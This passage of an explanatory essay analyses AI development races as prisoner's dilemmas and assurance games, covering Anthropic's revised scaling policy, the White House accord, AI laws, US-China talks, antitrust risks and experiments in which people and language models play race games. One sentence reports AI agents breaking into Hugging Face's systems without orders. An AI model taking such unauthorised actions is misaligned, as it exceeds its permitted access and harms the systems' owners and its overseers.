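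Row may not know Column's payoffs. Suppose Row has the payoffs of the assurance game and expects both to race if it does nothing. If Row binds itself to hold back, it gets 60 if Column also has assurance-game payoffs and 14 if Column has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Row therefore does better by binding itself if it thinks there is more than about a 35 per cent chance that Column has assurance-game payoffs. Without a binding promise, Row would need to be 53 per cent sure that Column would hold back before doing so itself, and even a Column with assurance-game payoffs might race if it distrusted Row.

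Companies can rarely bind themselves so completely. More often, a company that breaks a promise suffers some embarrassment and perhaps loses some staff. In the prisoner's dilemma, if breaking a promise lowered Row's payoff by 10, it would have the same effect as an expected fine of 10. Row would hold back if Column did but race if Column raced, even though it had promised to hold back unconditionally.

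### "If they do, we will"

In a conditional pledge, Row promises to hold back if Column does and to race if Column races. If the pledge is binding and Row can respond before Column builds a lead, Column's choice in the prisoner's dilemma is between mutual restraint, worth 60, and mutual racing, worth 50. Column therefore holds back, even though only Row has promised anything.

Row needs no help to keep the second half of this pledge, because racing is in its own interest if Column races. The first half is harder to keep, because Row could get 66 by racing once Column has held back. In the assurance game, Row would want to keep both halves, so a conditional pledge only describes what Row would do anyway. The pledge is still useful if Column believes it.

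If both companies pledge to match each other's restraint, they can both keep racing without breaking their word, because each can wait for the other to start. An assurance contract, like the one that five firms could sign for a common safety fund, solves this by binding all the signers at the same moment, once enough have signed. Until then, they may all race. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a company that signs gets a payoff of 60 if its rival also signs and 50 if it does not. A company that refuses gets 50 either way, so signing carries no risk, whereas holding back alone would lower its payoff by 16.

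Some treaties take effect only once enough parties have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has never taken effect because several of them have not ratified it. A demanding threshold protects those who sign, but it gives each required party a veto. An AI contract that required every frontier developer to sign, including the Chinese ones, would give each of them a veto too.

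### The right to leave

How long a commitment lasts depends on who can check it, who can punish a breach and who can withdraw. If a company can leave an agreement without warning, it can start racing while its rivals are still holding back, without breaking any rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is worth 66 to the company. If it must give its rivals enough notice to prepare, they will start racing when it does, and the company will get 50, less than the 60 it had as a member. A notice period can therefore deter withdrawal without any fine, provided the company does not race in secret before the period ends.

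Few parties would want a commitment they could never leave, because the danger might prove smaller than expected or a rival might cheat. Arms-control treaties usually allow withdrawal for this reason. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences required six months' notice, which the United States gave before leaving in 2002.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known commitment by an AI company, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, lasted two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) describes its principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. The "if" referred to Anthropic's own models, with no general condition about what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as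 saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The same reasoning counts against an unconditional promise in a prisoner's dilemma, though the policy acknowledges that the situation had not yet arisen.

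Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models appeared before the studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. A single company might also be unable to build some safeguards for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

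The new policy contains conditional pledges about "highly capable" models, which it roughly defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model** | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
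| **Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case** | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| **Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first pledge applies when Anthropic would lose little by holding back, and the second is a version of "if they do, we will". Neither requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, though that may be the most dangerous situation. If every company adopted the second pledge, each could wait for evidence that the others had acted first.

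Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that if the promise had always depended on rivals, the policy could have said so. The new policy supports the view that the promise did not depend on them, since it describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The 2023 text did allow the company to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless race, but ordinary competition did not qualify.

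The old promise had some effect. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the promise led it to build stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. Anthropic could bear the burden of those protections, but it withdrew the promise to pause when it expected that keeping it would become much more burdensome. A company would act this way if breaking its word carried only a moderate penalty.

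The new policy lets outsiders check some of what Anthropic does but gives them no power to penalise a breach. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases outside reviewers must assess it. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its mission, has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish a change before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so rivals relying on the old promise had no notice.

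### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a joint accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The one-page accord calls for each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team test those controls, work with an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the results.

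A company could do all of this and still develop AI as fast as possible. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Its main value as a commitment is that it may make the signatories' failures more visible. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to judge whether the company's controls work unless the auditor can publish its findings.

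The accord resembles the promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023. The companies said in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The new accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

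### What binding law adds

A company cannot release itself from a law as it can from its own policy. The voluntary measures and two of the laws compare as follows:

| Commitment | Who can check | Who can punish | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's scaling policy** | Reviewers that Anthropic selects | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic's board |
| **White House accord** | An auditor that each company hires | No court or regulator under the accord | Any signatory |
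| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU lawmakers |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | A state office | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State lawmakers |

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. A company could escape these powers only by giving up the European market. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its penalties are much weaker. A $3 million penalty equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

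Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring safety audits. Crowell & Moring also report that California created a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, which could make it harder for companies to choose lenient auditors.

Law can also enforce a company's own promises. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. They may change a framework but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act makes ignoring a promise riskier but still allows a company to withdraw one. Anthropic meets such legal duties through a separate document, so the Act does not necessarily bind it to everything in its scaling policy.

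None of these laws sets a maximum pace for AI development. They make a company more likely to take the precautions it describes, which slows the company down only if the precautions take time. A law that did limit the pace would last longer than a company's promise because lawmakers usually take months to repeal a law and debate the repeal in public. That would give every company time to see the change coming.

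### Talks between Washington and Beijing

No legislature can bind both the United States and China. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The announcement did not limit what either country may build, so there was no restraint for either side to verify or enforce.

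The channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid or government networks without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick and believable explanation could stop it from retaliating. An investor quoted in The Straits Times warned that this would depend on how the two governments defined an "incident" and who answered at each end. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

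The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the summit, his government had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The talks could help two governments in an assurance game learn that both would accept limits, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need to lead to inspections and penalties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

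World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a commentary on AI's prisoner's dilemmas, proposes starting with the widely shared aim of keeping AI from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. The two countries could observe this limit without signing anything, whereas a slowdown would need an agreement that each could verify. The limit requires less trust because neither government gains much when terrorists can make such weapons.

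### When restraint looks like a cartel

American courts could enforce a contract between American AI companies, but a contract to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, which is automatically illegal if its only purpose is to limit competition.

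Concern for safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Companies that signed an unlawful slowdown agreement probably could not sue a member that broke it, so they would lose the advantage that Schelling saw in the right to be sued. Even a public pledge to hold back if a rival does could be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had told investors that Valassis would end a price war if its only rival stopped pursuing Valassis's customers, and the Commission treated this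 as an invitation to collude.

Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google on 18 September 2026. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The users cited Amodei's September essay, his rivals' supportive replies that day and the July letter from AI company employees. They objected only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

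The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement existed. The public statements are weak evidence of one because none of them set a pace for the companies to follow. The letter asked for government support, and American law generally protects rivals who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. That protection would not cover a private deal between the companies to slow down while they waited for the government's answer.

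Other critics made the same charge outside court. David Sacks said the leading companies were pretending to need a suspension of antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, according to World Journal. The French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of seeking regulation that would favour them over competitors, according to *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* in The Indian Express.

A cartel and a safety agreement can have the same payoffs for their members. Companies that fix prices are also escaping a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the others but all earn more if none does. Competition law keeps them in the dilemma because customers benefit when companies compete. An agreement to slow AI development is different only if it protects the public from a danger that outweighs the loss of better products. The companies' profits are not evidence that it does, because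 they might rise either way.

Amodei proposes that the government mediate talks between companies or grant them a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This is true of measures each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but a joint limit on pace would be much riskier without legal protection. Holland & Knight find that existing law, including a statute that protects some joint research, offers only partial protection. They also note that a court would treat companies differently if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. That arrangement would be legally safer, but it would leave each company as free to race as before.

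An independent body could instead decide how safe a model must be before a company trains or releases it. Anthropic's scaling policy favours a similar arrangement, in which third parties judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety. Companies would then have to meet the same outside standard, without negotiating a pace among themselves. By contrast, the signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may itself raise antitrust concerns.

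A waiver would make an agreement lawful, but companies would still have to write penalties into it, and a later administration might withdraw its support. A statute could set both the limit and the penalties without requiring rivals to agree. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, covers risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. A statute limited to those subjects would, like the state laws, let each company choose its own pace.

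## What people and language models do when they play the race

Most of the game-theoretic models assume that players work out which choice serves them best and then make it. Researchers have tested this by having people, and later language models, play simplified AI races.

### A race between strangers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". In all, 340 people finished.

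In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and players who were level split the prize.

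Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that the player, after winning, would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The maximum risk determines which game the players are in. The table gives the expected payoffs if each player had to choose at the start between always Safe and always Unsafe, followed by what people did from the second round on:

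| Maximum risk | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Game | Confidence needed to hold back | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No level is enough | 64.0% |
| **60%** | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% | 55.8% |
| **90%** | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% | 56.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no measurable difference, although on these payoffs it should have made restraint much easier. This was the main comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance.

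People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers added that version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the version with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference in how often people chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

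Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which created a temptation not shown in the table. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and one player always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race, the other could choose Unsafe once, win by half a step and face only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points instead of 59. A player therefore needs to be ready to respond to an Unsafe move, as tit for tat does. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, tit for tat was the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, while at 10 and 60 per cent every equilibrium strategy began with an Unsafe move.

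### Rivals, first moves and falling behind

After the registered comparison found no effect, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made after the first round. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last choice. Among players who were about level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 83 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this probably reflects differences between pairs, because the effect is about half as large and falls just short of statistical significance in an analysis that gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play.

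People who opened with an Unsafe move had about 24 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe later, although this result is borderline in the fullest analysis.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with odds of an Unsafe choice that were about a quarter lower, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show a slight effect in the opposite direction. These patterns don't establish causation, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

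Players' attitudes to risk explained almost nothing about their choices in the race. Before it began, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss for either 2 or 70 points. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

### Why warnings may not be enough

Enough danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but convincing developers that racing is dangerous may not stop them from racing. People in this experiment accepted a higher risk as readily as a lower one, even though the screen showed their personal risk in every round. A winner who had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time faced about a 34 per cent chance of losing everything in the 60 per cent version and about 50 per cent in the 90 per cent version.

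If developers behave the same way, more alarming evidence will do little by itself while each expects its rivals to race. It would have to come with something that changes those expectations, such as an inspection or a conditional pledge. Fernández Domingos and Han likewise recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, but they did not test them. Visibility alone was evidently not enough for the players, who chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk, which is more than AI companies can see of one another.

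The experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival.

### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026 a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the game to language models. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play against copies of themselves and compared the first five rounds with those of the human players. They also measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice:

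| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | Who is ahead, and by how much |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | Maximum risk |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| **People** | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% | Maximum risk |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 73% to 83% | Opponent's last move |
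| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% | Maximum risk |

The paper's subtitle refers to the models' "extreme policies", meaning that each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people at every level of risk ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe. Not all the models were reckless, and three of the seven were much more cautious than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both beginning with mutual restraint.

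An average can hide a policy that depends on the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its average of 33 per cent suggests that it switched between the 10 and 60 per cent versions, where the game changes from deadlock to an assurance game. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

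The contrast in diversity is partly a result of the design. Sixty results from one model are more like sixty races by one person than races by sixty people, and a model playing its own copy never faces an opponent with different tendencies. The models were also easy to steer. Five of the seven were given instructions describing the company's executive, with descriptions ranging from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured taste for risk had made no difference.

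Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two smallest OpenAI models:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 16% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |
| **4** | 27% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe |
| **5** | 22% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Adding rivals did not steadily increase the danger, although it usually does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in these groups than in pairs, but the payoffs and instructions also differed, so the cause is unclear.

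In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which resembles fear of falling behind. With a bold executive, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Unsafe moves carry a player further, so the players who choose them most often tend to end up in front. Pham and colleagues suspect that this explains most of the reversal, rather than any effect of leading. The same problem makes the effect of position hard to measure in people.

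A language model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an older, smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices ranged from none to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The seven models may understand the game much better, but they have not been given the same test, so their moves are uncertain evidence of strategy.

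### Advice in 1,535 dilemmas

Language models may affect real races as advisers, which is the role they play in *GT-HarmBench*. In one of its scenarios, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. The model recommends an action to each side, and its answer counts as a success if the two recommendations together give the best total outcome. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, produced these results:

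| Game | Scenarios | Jointly best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 490 | 47% |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% |
| **Stag hunt (assurance game)** | 317 | 57% |
| **Pure coordination** | 180 | 80% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 141 | 47% |
| **No conflict** | 28 | 100% |
| **All games** | 1,535 | 61% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that recommends racing is giving sound advice to a client that cares only about its own payoff, but in a stag hunt the same advice suggests a lack of trust or a misreading of the game.

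Individual models did not reliably distinguish prisoner's dilemmas from stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 85 per cent of stag hunts, roughly as game theory predicts. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, with 59 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 31 per cent in stag hunts. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

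The results provide little evidence about which game AI developers are really in. Another language model, GPT-5.1, matched risks from a public catalogue to the games. In its matching, an average of three games could describe the same risk. It then wrote the scenarios to fit each game.

The wording of the games changed the models' advice considerably. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of jointly best outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by about 11 percentage points. With the stories removed and only the payoffs left, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who describes a rivalry to a model as a payoff matrix may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the people and dangers involved. In pure coordination games, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage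 points, so some of the models' apparent focal points were just the first option listed.

The researchers also told six of the models that the two sides could use a device such as a contract or a mediator. Without a device, these models reached the best joint outcome 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this to about 93 per cent. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points, and messages, penalties and side payments fell in between.

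In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often recommended driving straight on, and the two sides crashed when both models did this. The mediator's success may also be partly due to the models' tendency to follow instructions. A government that received the same recommendation would be freer to ignore it.

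### Role-playing companies and governments

An earlier source is more detailed but less exact. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams, usually of two or three people, played the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They could negotiate, spy, attack and keep their research secret.

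Companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Teams struggled to cooperate unless a government stepped in, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc was losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, much as both advocates and critics of deterrence by sabotage expect. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

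These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators, who had written records of only 17 of the sessions. The facilitators also helped design the game and decided the results of players' actions, so their expectations could shape the story. Many players already worked on AI or its risks, or were training to. The sessions are useful for finding moves that a payoff matrix leaves out, such as lying to a regulator, but not for estimating how often real governments would make them.

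### From a two-pound prize to a government's decision

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed payment. The effect of higher stakes is hard to guess. They might make people more careful, but they would also make winning more attractive. In the experiments on focal points, larger rewards helped players coordinate only when both earned the same.

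The researchers also invented the payoffs and told the players what they were. AI developers have to estimate the prize and the danger for themselves, and they disagree about both. An experiment that fixes the risk at 60 per cent can show how people play that game, but not whether the real race resembles it.

Each player decided alone and had two minutes for each choice. But a company's board hears from engineers, lawyers and investors, and a government hears from rival agencies and answers to voters. Involving more people might correct a rash decision, or it might give influence to those whose careers depend on winning. Neither this experiment nor the tests of language models can show which is more likely.

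The most important difference between the experiment and a real AI race is probably who bears the risk. In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, so losing protected a player. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe could choose Safe once, copy the rival afterwards and finish half a step behind. That player would keep 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for one who matched the rival from the start. Coming second in a real race would not protect a company from an AI catastrophe.

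People might race more or less cautiously if the risk also fell on others. Racers in the experiment bore all the risk they created, so even a selfish player had more reason for caution than a developer that shifts much of its risk onto others. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would refuse to gamble with other people's lives. The experiments on collective risk suggest that such concern is unreliable, since half the groups facing a 90 per cent chance of a shared loss still failed to prevent it.

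Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later versions of their race. If teams also made the decisions and a setback hurt both sides, the results would be better evidence of how boards and governments might respond to those remedies.
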